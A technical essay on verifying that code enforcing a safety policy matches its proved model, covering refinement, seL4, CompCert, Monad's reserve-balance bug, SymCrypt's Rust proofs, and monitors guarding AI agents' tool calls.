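# Closing the gap between a verified safety policy and the code that enforces it

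## What is proved, what runs, and where the two can part

A safety policy for a computer system sets out which actions the system may take. An engineer can write the policy as a mathematical description, called the policy model, and prove theorems about it, such as that no sequence of requests can push spending above a limit. A separate program, the monitor, enforces the policy by allowing or denying each proposed action. Other code intercepts the actions, supplies the facts that decisions depend on, and carries the decisions out. The monitor and this code together make up the control layer. A theorem about the policy model protects people only to the extent that the control layer behaves as the model does. Showing that it does takes separate work, and a correct proof about the model is no evidence that anyone has done that work.

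### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user running the program may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

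Anderson set three requirements. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the monitor exempts some programs from its checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. A monitor that an attacker can alter gives no protection. Without a complete analysis, nobody can know that the monitor decides correctly in every case. The report's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

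The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, shows how a system could fail these requirements. Its hardware acted as a monitor of sorts by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs called the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not meet the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

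Anderson also said that certifying a secure system would require proving that the system the model represents is secure and demonstrating that the implementation corresponds to the model. Most of the techniques in the following sections are ways to demonstrate that correspondence.

Engineers now put reference monitors in front of AI agents, which are language models that act by sending structured requests, or tool calls, to other software. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes a monitor that suspends each proposed tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and blocks the call if the policy rules that state out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an arbitrary process, and enforcing the policy outside it. The safety argument then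 depends heavily on the monitor and no longer on how the language model behaves.

### A spending limit, and a program that gets it wrong

Suppose an agent may spend 100 units in total and has already spent 60. Write *s* for the amount spent and *a* for the amount the agent now requests. The policy model allows the request when

*a* > 0 and *s* + *a* ≤ 100,

and denies it otherwise. After an allowed request, *s* grows by *a*; after a denied one it stays put. A request for 30 brings the total to 90, so the model allows it. A second request for 30 would bring the total to 120, so the model denies it. Proving that spending never exceeds 100 takes two lines: the total starts at 60, and each step either leaves it alone or moves it to a number the rule has just compared with 100.

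The numbers in that proof are ordinary integers. Suppose the monitor instead stores amounts as 8-bit unsigned numbers, which run from 0 to 255, so that a sum past 255 starts again from 0. The line of code can still look exactly like the rule above. If the agent has already spent 60 and requests 200, the true sum is 260, but the stored sum is 260 − 256 = 4. Because 4 is less than 100, the monitor allows the request, and the agent has now spent 260 units against a limit of 100. If the program also saves 4 as its new record of spending, the monitor will allow another 96.

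The fault is easy to miss. With 60 spent, the program answers every request from 1 to 195 correctly and gets only those from 196 to 255 wrong. A tester who tried 30, 40, 41 and 100 would see the program agree with the model each time. The theorem about the model is still true despite the fault in the program.

### The chain from intention to running process

Several translations lie between what somebody wants and what a processor does, and each can introduce its own kind of error. The intention becomes a specification, then an executable model, then source code, then a binary, and finally a running process. Adapters connect that process to the world by turning real tool calls and system state into the terms the policy model uses.

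The specification may not state the rule its owner intended. In the example above, the owner of the budget may have meant 100 units including fees, but the rule leaves fees out. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) use a travel budget of 2,000 euros that explicitly includes fees. Had they left fees out, they could have proved the same kind of theorem about a limit nobody wanted. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for customer-service agents in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They used an AI tool to draft the rules from natural-language policies, then corrected the drafts by hand. They warn that their proofs do not catch errors or omissions made at that stage.

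A safety condition can also be true only because it has nothing to check. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the core loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for running AI agents, using specifications drafted by language models. In one configuration, the model left a field of the specification unwritten. A safety condition on that field's contents was automatically true because the field was always empty, so the proof checker accepted it and the effect it should have governed went unchecked.

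A specification may describe the right answer without giving a way to compute it. The executable model supplies the method, which must also handle awkward cases such as missing data. For example, a rule might allow a payment unless the account is frozen. If the account's status is missing and the evaluator treats "missing" as "not frozen", it will allow the payment without evidence that the account isn't frozen. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by treating missing data as an error, and their monitor denies any request whose evaluation produces an error.

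The 8-bit fault enters between the executable model and the source code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) already had a working Haskell prototype of their kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. They rewrote it by hand in about 8,700 lines of C because Haskell programs need supporting code at run time that is much larger than the kernel itself, and because Haskell's automatic memory management does not suit real-time systems. Such a rewrite introduces fixed-width numbers, pointers and rules about the order of evaluation, any of which can make the program differ from the model.

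The compiler then turns source code into a binary, and it can make mistakes. Klein and colleagues did not trust their compiler to handle tightly packed data fields predictably, so they wrote a tool that generates ordinary C code to handle them. Long before that, Anderson had asked that compilers and linkers either be certified or produce output that someone can check independently.

An operator may start an old binary, or the right one with the wrong settings. Even with the right binary and settings, seL4's proof depends on conditions listed in *What the Proofs Assume*: nobody has tampered with the hardware, the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the code managing its caches is correct.

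Adapters cause a different problem, because they can give false facts to a perfect monitor. In the example, if the adapter reports spending of 60 but leaves out a payment of 20 still in progress, the true total is 80, and the monitor will allow a request for 30 that takes spending to 110. Another route to the money may bypass the monitor entirely. This would break complete mediation, the condition that no action can take effect without passing the monitor. Sankar and colleagues state accurate facts and complete mediation as assumptions of their guarantee.

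Moon and Varshney sort the ways a deployed system like theirs can fail into three kinds: a refinement proof does not go through, an effect bypasses the monitored interface, or the policy misses what people intended. Only the first is detected automatically, because the proof checker rejects the failed proof. They add that their theorem holds relative to a formal state machine, "not relative to the running Python", so part of the chain from policy to code depends on testing and on trust in their tools.

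### Refinement and equivalence

To connect a program to a model one needs an exact relation between them. Take a behaviour to be a sequence of events visible from outside: here, requests and the monitor's answers. A program refines a model when every behaviour of the program is also a behaviour of the model. If *B(P)* is the set of the program's behaviours and *B(M)* the set of the model's, then refinement is the inclusion

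*B(P)* ⊆ *B(M)*.

The program's internal behavior does not have to match the model's. Bílý, Matheja and Müller (2021), in *Flexible Refinement Proofs in Separation Logic*, make this explicit by comparing the two only on the variables that the environment can observe.

Inclusion makes a safety proof about the model apply to the code. If no behaviour in *B(M)* contains a forbidden event, and every behaviour in *B(P)* is also in *B(M)*, then no behaviour in *B(P)* contains one either. The 8-bit monitor fails the inclusion test because it allows a request for 200 after 60 has been spent, a behaviour the model lacks. Inclusion is also transitive. Klein and colleagues proved that their C code refines an executable specification and that this specification refines a more abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. Both proofs use forward simulation, which matches each step of the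 program to steps of the model.

The benefit is that people can analyse the model instead of the code. Klein and colleagues report that their abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts throughout.

Refinement often usefully lets a program do less than its model permits. Bílý and colleagues give a model that prints successive integers from any non-negative starting value. Their program always starts at 0, and it refines the model because the model allows that choice. The same freedom can be harmful in a monitor. Suppose the spending rule permits the monitor to allow any request that keeps the total within 100, but also permits it to deny any request. Then a program that denies every request refines the model, and it is safe but useless.

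Equivalence rules this out by requiring *B(P)* = *B(M)*, so the program must also do everything the model does. The rule as first stated allows a request exactly when the conditions hold, so it fixes one answer for each request. A program that refines this rule and always answers must give that same answer, which makes it equivalent to the rule. Anyone judging a claim of refinement should therefore check whether the model permits needless denials. Sankar and colleagues proved equivalence for their evaluator, showing that it returns true exactly when the history of events satisfies the policy's formal meaning.

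A monitor must also always answer. One that hangs on its first request never allows anything forbidden, and proving that the program's finite behaviours are all included in the model's does not rule it out. Klein and colleagues proved separately that every call to their kernel finishes. Secrecy also needs separate treatment, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on comparing several runs. A program can refine its model and still leak a secret by using it to choose among the answers the model permits.

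### What stays trusted

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For Klein and colleagues in 2009, it included the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, and the hardware. As the seL4 project explains, a later proof about the binary removed the need to trust the compiler and linker. Different authors use the term differently, so their lists are not directly comparable. For example, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the monitor and the policy whether or not anyone has proved them correct.

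The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the 2009 proof. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code. This is some evidence that, once a proof exists, faults turn up in the parts it does not cover, but it comes from a single kernel with an expert team. The record also excludes mistakes in the specification, because a "functional correctness defect" means a departure from the specification.

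Engineers have six main ways to connect a policy model to running code, and they often combine them. None can show whether the policy matches what was intended, and none secures the adapters on its own.

- Prove that the hand-written source code refines the model. The compiler, the hardware and the formal account of the programming language stay trusted.
- Compile the source with a verified compiler, one whose makers have proved that it preserves the behaviour of every program it accepts. Whether the source matched the model in the first place remains open, and any build step outside the compiler's proof stays trusted.
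- Use translation validation, which checks after each compilation that this particular binary refines this particular source. Trust moves from the compiler to the checker and to the formal descriptions of the two languages.
- Generate the monitor's code from the policy together with a proof that it is correct. If the proof ends at source code, the compiler stays trusted.
- Run the model itself as the monitor, so that no second version exists to disagree with it. The compiler and run-time system of the model's language stay trusted, which is the cost that Klein and colleagues declined to pay with Haskell.
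- Test the production code against the model, for instance by differential testing, which runs both on the same generated inputs and compares the answers. Every input that no test tried stays trusted, and in the spending example that could easily include everything from 196 to 255.

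## Proving that hand-written code follows the model

Programmers usually write a monitor by hand, in a language such as C, C++ or Rust, because it has to be fast and fit into existing software. Such a program has too many possible runs to compare each one with the model, so forward simulation reduces the refinement proof to checking single steps instead.

### Forward simulation on the spending limit

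*Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (Cock, Klein and Sewell, 2008) gives the seL4 team's definition. It treats both the model and the program as machines that start in some state, change state when an event arrives, and expose part of their state. Whoever does the proof chooses a state relation, which pairs each program state with the model states it stands for. In the spending example, the model's state is an integer *s*, the total spent, and the program's state is a byte *m*. The natural relation is *m* = *s*.

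The proof then has three obligations:

1. Every state in which the program can start is related to a state in which the model can start.
2. If *m* and *s* are related and a request takes the program from *m* to *m′*, then the same request can take the model from *s* to some *s′* that is related to *m′*, with the same answer.
3. Related states look the same from outside.

Refinement follows by induction. The program and the model start in related states, and each program step has a matching model step that leaves their states related. Any run of the program therefore has a matching run of the model with the same answers.

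The 8-bit monitor meets most of this. It meets the first obligation because it starts with *m* = 60 and the model starts with *s* = 60, and the third because equal totals look equal from outside. The second holds for denials. The program denies a request *a* when *a* is 0 or when (*m* + *a*) mod 256 is above 100. Wrapping can only make a sum smaller, so the true sum is above 100 too, and the model also denies the request.

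The proof fails when the program allows a request. The program's test establishes that (*s* + *a*) mod 256 ≤ 100, but the proof requires *s* + *a* ≤ 100. The two are equivalent when *s* + *a* is below 256. But if *s* = 60 and *a* = 200, the test establishes only that 4 ≤ 100, while the proof requires 260 ≤ 100. A proof assistant, software for writing and checking formal proofs, would leave that goal open, and it can't be proved because it is false for these values. Loosening the relation to "equal modulo 256" wouldn't help, because the program would still allow the request and the model would still deny it.

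One repair is to test *a* ≤ 100 − *m* instead of adding first. This works only if *m* is at most 100. If *m* were 200, then 100 − 200 would wrap to 156 and the program would allow a request for 50. The state relation alone allows *m* = 200, but the theorem about the model rules it out by showing that *s* never passes 100. A fact like this, which is true at the start and after every step, is called an invariant. Cock and colleagues let each obligation assume invariants as preconditions. If we assume *s* ≤ 100, the subtraction can't wrap, the test is equivalent to *s* + *a* ≤ 100, and the new total fits in a byte.

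The same invariant then holds for the repaired code. Any state the program can reach is related to a state the model can reach. The model's total is at most 100 in that state, and *m* = *s*, so the byte is also at most 100. This argument applies only to the parts of the program's state that the relation covers. If the program kept a log of payments and the relation left it out, the proof would show nothing about the log's contents.

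Cock and colleagues split the second obligation into one for each function in the program and prove rules for combining the results, so several people could work on the proof at once. They also require that the program can fail, for instance by crashing, only where the model can fail, so proving that the model never fails is enough to show that the program never does.

### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel: it provides memory management, scheduling, messages between programs and access control, and leaves everything else, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and carries rights to it. The 2009 proof by Klein and colleagues is the standard example of forward simulation on a real system, and it relates three descriptions of the kernel.

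The scheduler shows how they differ. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers. The team produced the executable specification by automatically translating their Haskell prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. They didn't need to trust the translation, because the proof is about its output, not the Haskell.

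| Layer | Lines of Haskell or C | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | about 75 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 | 13,000 | about 80 |
| C implementation | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 |

The first refinement, from abstract to executable specification, took about 110,000 lines of proof and 8 person-years. About 80% of that effort went into invariants. Some were simple, such as the requirement that links in a list point back to the right places. The hardest concerned deletion and required that nothing still refer to the old contents of a piece of memory when the kernel reuses it. Invariants take so much effort because the proof must show that every kernel operation preserves all of them, even those about unrelated data.

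The second refinement, from executable specification to C, took 55,000 lines and under 3 person-years. The team needed no invariants on the C code, but they needed a mathematical account of C, which they built by starting with a model of memory as a function from addresses to bytes. They also avoided some C features, including `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable.

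Even seL4's abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words and rarely natural numbers. If the spending monitor's policy model also used 8-bit arithmetic, the faulty program would refine it, and someone would discover the fault only when trying to prove that the model enforces the spending limit. The C proof led the seL4 team to write 34 such implementation limits into their specifications, including the largest permitted identifier for an address space.

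The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about 6 person-years.

The two steps caught different faults. The first led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed errors in algorithms or design, such as missing checks on what users supply. Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof then exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places someone had forgotten to update. In one, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing with NULL, but the hardware signals it with 0xFF. Many of the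 defects could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. Comparing 16 with 144 slightly understates what testing can find, since the 16 came from people using the kernel and not from a deliberate effort to break it.

Changing the code also means updating the proof. Adding a system call that batches several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of single-use capability touched under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. For anyone maintaining a verified monitor, the number of invariants a change breaks is a better guide to the proof effort than the number of lines it touches.

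The seL4 project's current list of assumptions is shorter than it was in 2009. On some processors, a later proof covers the binary, and the ARM assembly code that the proof assumes is correct is down to about 340 lines. Two of the remaining assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that any device able to write to memory without going through the processor is either absent or has a trustworthy driver, since a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The second is that the kernel's own view of memory is well behaved. The team proved conditions to justify this, but no machine has checked that the list is complete. The project considers an error in Isabelle itself much less likely to cause problems than a false assumption.

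### Why refinement can leak a secret

Refinement preserves the model's safety properties in the program, but it doesn't automatically preserve secrecy, because secrecy depends on comparing runs. An observer learns nothing about a secret from an output only if the system could have produced the same output with a different secret.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of a refinement that leaks a secret. A system may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Someone who sees a 1 can't infer the secret, because the system could have output 1 either way. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system, since the system permits that choice every time, but it reveals the secret. The refinement removed the runs that output 1 while the secret was 0, and the secret was protected only because those runs were possible.

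A monitor can also leak information despite a valid refinement proof. Suppose the policy model lets the implementer choose whether to grant or deny requests above 50 units, and the implementer denies them only for users who are under investigation. No user exceeds the limit, so the refinement proof succeeds, but any user can find out whether they are under investigation by requesting 51 units.

seL4's abstract scheduler, which may pick any thread that is ready, leaves exactly this kind of choice open. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, describe a leaky scheduler that runs a low-security thread or not depending on whether a high-security thread is ready. Their remedy is a definition of secrecy that rules out every unresolved choice whose outcome a program could see. A specification that meets it leaves the implementer no visible choice to resolve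 badly, so refinement preserves secrecy after all.

The original seL4 specification didn't meet this definition. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, spent about 23 of the project's 51 person-months making it more deterministic and redoing the refinement proof for the new version. They also replaced the scheduler with one that runs partitions, which are isolated groups of programs, in a fixed order and for fixed lengths of time. Even so, they think proving secrecy about the specification took roughly a tenth of the effort of proving it directly about the C code.

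The work uncovered leaks that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own capability may be able to tell whether another partition still holds one. The team dealt with this by assuming that a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary is kept where no program can reach it, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system set up without those copies.

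The proof does not cover timing. A partition can overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ends, and programs that share a processor cache can affect each other's speed. Anyone judging a claim that a monitor keeps secrets should look for a separate secrecy theorem, the setup it assumes, and some treatment of timing, because a refinement proof provides none of these.

### A proved model and a faulty program: Monad's reserve balance

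The Monad blockchain illustrates the gap between proving a model and proving the code. In 2026 Category Labs, which develops Monad's software, published an account of the blockchain's reserve-balance mechanism. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, so they accept each transaction based on balances about three blocks old. If the sender has spent the money in the meantime, they can't pay the fee when the transaction runs, and the software stops executing the block, which can halt the chain. To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees. At the end of each transaction, the software checks whether any account's reserve has been cut into and, with some exceptions, undoes the transaction if so.

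In July 2025, before anyone had written the code, the company spent four person-weeks using the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove the central property, that any accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. This exposed a flaw in the design, which checked only the sender's balance although one person's transaction can sometimes spend another's money. The proof about the corrected model was sound, but the C++ program written afterwards crashed a node on Monad's test network because a transaction could not pay its fee.

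The fault lay in how the program runs transactions in parallel. Monad does this to save time, using guesses about what earlier transactions will do. It records its assumptions about the balances each transaction reads, and reruns the transaction if any prove false. A colleague had just relaxed this rule. For a transfer of 1 MON, for example, the program now recorded only that the balance must be at least 1, so a harmless change no longer forced a rerun. The reserve check, which other programmers were writing on a separate branch, needed the balance from before the transaction but did not record the right assumption when reading it. If an earlier transaction then changed that balance, the check could pass using an outdated number.

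Only some orderings of the parallel work triggered the fault, so one node crashed while the others kept running. The company fixed the fault long before the main network launched. The model describes only the results users see, so it contains no guessing or parallel work, and no theorem about it could have revealed the fault. Forward simulation requires the balance the code reads to equal the balance in the model, but here the two could differ.

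Concurrency makes the relation between code and model harder to state, because it has to hold while other threads are partway through their work. In an example from Bílý and colleagues, two threads take turns printing numbers, one the even and the other the odd, and each keeps a private count. A thread's count matches the model's counter only when it is that thread's turn. Bílý and colleagues handle this with ghost variables, which exist only in the proof and record how far each thread has got.

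Category Labs later proved that the C++ function for the reserve check is equivalent to the model, and believes that attempting the proof earlier would have exposed the fault. The proof uses BRiCk, a framework that copies the structure of C++ code into Rocq almost unchanged and supplies a logical rule for each construct.

Such proofs can also catch faults that depend on the compiler. While verifying a separate function, the company found code that read one 32-byte block through a pointer to the neighbouring block. The blocks are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard forbids such a read, and a compiler may optimize code as if it never happens. In a small demonstration of the same mistake, an optimized program overwrote a stored 123 with 0 and then still returned 123, which the rules of C++ allow.

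The company also tested whether AI models could have caught its faults without any proof. It used the C++ fault and a design fault in a feature that would have let users change their own reserve. The table gives the results, all from 2026.

| Fault | AI model | Plain review | With a formal specification or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | GPT-5.2 | not reported | found, when asked for a counterexample |
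| Design | GPT-5.4 | found | not reported |
| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | missed | found while attempting a proof |
| Design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | missed | found using an old proof of another design |
| Design | Claude Opus 4.8 | found | not reported |
| C++ code | Claude Opus 4.8 | missed | missed at first, then found when asked for a counterexample |

The formal material seems to help, though Category Labs warns that the sample is too small for definite conclusions. It also can't tell whether the newer models' training data included its earlier proofs. In the C++ trial, Opus 4.8 first responded to the specification with a bogus proof sketch. It found the fault only when the company gave it the same specification and explicitly asked for a counterexample, so the specification and the request may both have mattered.

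The proofs rest on seven assumptions about how transactions can affect accounts. The other half of the mechanism, which decides whether to accept a transaction, is a Rust program that nobody has yet proved correct. The fee theorem also does not rule out needless refusals, and an internal review found the software undoing some transactions unnecessarily. The company says a second theorem would have prevented this by allowing the software to undo a transaction only if that transaction could leave a later one unable to pay.

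### Proving production Rust in Lean

Microsoft's engineers use Rust to write new algorithms for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean, where other engineers prove it correct. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the first results, which are complete proofs for two algorithms that already run in preview builds of Windows. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key and is designed to resist quantum computers, and SHA-3 computes short fingerprints of data.

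The model here is a public standard. Engineers copy it into Lean nearly line by line so a cryptographer can compare the two. The Lean version also runs, so the team can check it against the standard's official test cases before proving anything about the Rust code.

One function in ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, works through a list of 256 numbers in pairs and overwrites them with new values. Its Lean translation takes a list and returns either a new list or, if the Rust code would have stopped with an error, a failure. The theorem is that, for every well-formed list, the translated function succeeds and gives the same mathematical result as the standard.

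The translation works because Rust doesn't let one part of a program reach a piece of data while another part can change it. Aeneas can therefore treat a change to memory as a new value, and the proofs avoid most of the reasoning about pointers that made seL4's C code hard to verify. Programmers don't have to write their code differently.

In exchange, the proof depends on a more ambitious translation. Aeneas turns Rust into mathematical functions, and a mistake in the translation could make the theorem true of the Lean version but false of the program. Category Labs chose BRiCk to avoid this kind of translation for C++, arguing that a plain copy of the code's structure is easier to trust. Rust's stricter rules make the case for Aeneas stronger than it would be for C++, but the proof still relies on Aeneas and the Rust compiler being correct. Microsoft's proof also relies on hand-reviewed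 models of certain low-level operations, such as special processor instructions. For each verified function, Microsoft publishes a page listing the theorem's conditions and remaining assumptions, so a programmer who doesn't know Lean can notice when a theorem is too weak.

### What AI agents have done to the cost

In 2009 labour was the main obstacle to proofs like seL4's. AI agents have since taken over much of that work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler. The proof took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, while a comparable one had taken the same researcher several months by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems built specifically to search for proofs.

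Agents can now do the proof for a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a formal model of the RISC-V processor. Its two authors gave Claude 6,058 prompts, and the agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours, often several at once. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers.

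*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates a much higher cost, between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, for repeating the seL4 proof with one existing agent. The estimate multiplies seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, the agent's average cost per benchmark problem. But many of seL4's goals may be much easier than a benchmark problem, and the estimate uses pay-per-use prices, while the xv6 project paid flat subscriptions. The xv6 figure leaves out the authors' own time, but it is still the better guide to what a small team can do because it comes from a finished proof.

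Proofs written by AI can be as trustworthy as those written by people. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI provers on cryptographic code for the Ethereum blockchain, and Lean's small core checked every proof. A prover can't get a false theorem accepted, provided the checker is sound and the prover hasn't slipped in an extra assumption.

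Category Labs has seen agents waste days trying to prove a false theorem, then find a counterexample at once when asked for one. The company now writes the theorem first, asks for counterexamples, corrects the design, and only then asks for a proof. It expects that agents could do more than 95% of its original four-week proof, and it now plans to verify all of Monad's execution software. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one, and the checker can't help with that.

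## Using a compiler that has been proved correct

Category Labs proved a C++ function correct and Microsoft proved two Rust algorithms correct, but processors run the binaries that compilers produce from such code. A proof about source code establishes what the program does under the rules of its language. It doesn't extend to the binary until someone shows that the compiler followed those rules.

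Compilers sometimes introduce errors into correct programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, that miscompiled a comparison of two one-byte numbers. The compiled function treated 1 as greater than 255 at every optimization level. A monitor that used this comparison to check a request against the remaining budget could have approved a request for 255 units with only 1 unit left, and no proof about the monitor's source code would have revealed the fault.

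C adds a further difficulty because its standard gives some programs no meaning. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer. Anything may happen once a program does one of these things, and a compiler may assume that it never does. Suppose the spending monitor uses signed numbers and guards against overflow by denying any request that makes the total smaller. Adding a positive amount never makes a total smaller unless it overflows, so a compiler can delete the guard. Yang and colleagues mention a real case from Native Client, Google's system for confining untrusted code. After a routine rewrite, one of its safety checks shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing.

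### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the property that such a compiler should have. Write *S* for a source program, *A* for an assembly program, and *B(S)* and *B(A)* for their sets of behaviours. Then, for every *S* and *A*:

if the compiler turns *S* into *A* without reporting an error, and *S* is safe, then *B(A)* ⊆ *B(S)*.

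A behaviour is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, and whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by attempting an undefined operation. A program is safe if none of its behaviours goes wrong. The conclusion is that the compiled program refines the source program, which serves as the model. Requiring both programs to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict, because C often leaves the order of evaluation open and the compiler has to choose one.

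A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so whether CompCert accepts useful programs has to be tested. The safety condition is more demanding, because someone has to establish it for each monitor. If a monitor does go wrong, part of the guarantee still holds. The conclusion in CompCert's manual is that the assembly's behaviour "improves on" one that the source allows, meaning that the two agree up to the undefined operation. A monitor that first goes wrong on its thousandth request therefore answers the first 999 as its source prescribes, but the theorem does not cover its behaviour after that.

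CompCert has its own mathematical definition of C, which settles some questions that the standard leaves open. For instance, signed overflow has a definite result, so CompCert would keep the guard described above. Dereferencing a null pointer or accessing an array out of bounds is still undefined behavior.

Carrying a safety property down to the assembly now takes one line. Let Σ be the set of behaviours in which spending never exceeds 100. Suppose a proof about the monitor's source shows that *S* is safe and that *B(S)* ⊆ Σ. If CompCert produces *A*, then

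*B(A)* ⊆ *B(S)* ⊆ Σ.

The same argument works with the policy model in place of Σ, so if the source refines the model, the assembly does too, and nobody has to prove anything about the assembly itself. But CompCert would also preserve the fault in the unsafe 8-bit monitor, because unsigned numbers wrap by the rules of C, which makes that program safe in Leroy's sense.

The property must concern behavior that counts as observable. This includes the monitor's answers if the program outputs them, but not running time or memory use. The theorem therefore can't rule out a timing leak or show that the monitor has enough stack space.

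### Many small passes

The compiler that Leroy describes translates programs to PowerPC assembly in 14 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. The repaired test in the spending monitor is *a* ≤ 100 − *m*, where *m* is the amount already spent.

The first passes remove features specific to C. They reduce every kind of loop to one basic form and replace the symbol `<=`, which has several meanings in C, with a comparison for one particular type of number. They also take local variables out of memory if the program never uses their addresses. Instruction selection then looks for operations that the processor can do with one instruction, such as adding a constant. Next, CompCert turns each function into a graph of simple instructions that operate on temporaries, which are named values in unlimited supply. It optimizes this graph, for example by computing constant expressions before the program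 runs. Register allocation then assigns each temporary to one of the processor's few registers or to a place on the stack. The remaining passes put the instructions in sequence, add the moves that function calls need, lay out the stack and write PowerPC instructions.

Each of these languages has a formal definition, and each pass has its own simulation proof. The proof matches each step of the pass's input program to steps of its output program, the opposite direction from seL4's proof. Leroy could use this easier direction because the output program is deterministic, meaning that a given sequence of inputs leads to only one behaviour. If the source is safe and has behaviour *b*, the simulation shows that the output also has behaviour *b*, so it can't have a bad one.

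The proofs then compose, as seL4's two refinement proofs do. Each pass also guarantees that its output is safe if its input is, which is the condition the next pass needs. Anyone who adds an optimization between two passes has to prove only that optimization correct.

The 2009 version took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 76% were proof and 14% were the compiler's algorithms. Leroy wrote those algorithms in Rocq's built-in programming language, so the proof is about the compiler's actual code. Rocq then translates that code into OCaml so it can run.

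### Untrusted algorithms with proved checkers

For some algorithms, such as register allocation, checking a result is much easier than proving the algorithm correct. In the spending monitor, the compiler computes 100 − *m*, stores it in a temporary *t*, and compares *a* with *t*. The program still needs *a*, *m* and *t* at that point, so no two of them may share a register. Nothing reads *t* after the comparison, so its register is free for the new total.

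Suppose a faulty allocator puts *a* and *t* in the same register. Computing *t* overwrites *a*, so the comparison tests whether *t* is at most *t*, which is always true, and the monitor allows every request.

CompCert first works out which temporaries the program may still read at each point. From this it builds a graph that joins every pair of temporaries that must not share a register, and Leroy proved that the graph leaves out no such pair. Choosing registers then amounts to colouring the graph so that joined temporaries get different colours. Good colourings are hard to find, so CompCert uses a heuristic, which Leroy judged difficult to prove correct directly and left unproved. A small proved checker then confirms, among other things, that joined temporaries have different registers. In the faulty case, it would find *a* and *t* joined but in the same register, and compilation would stop.

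The simulation proof uses only what the checker has confirmed. If *R(r)* is the value of temporary *r* before allocation, φ(*r*) the register or stack place assigned to it, and *R′* the values held in those places, the relation between states is

*R(r)* = *R′*(φ(*r*)) for every *r* that the program may still read.

Leroy shows that an unproved algorithm followed by a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved algorithm. Whatever the unproved algorithm does, the worst outcome is a failed compilation or slow code. Since version 2.0 in 2013, CompCert has used a register allocator whose result it checks afterwards.

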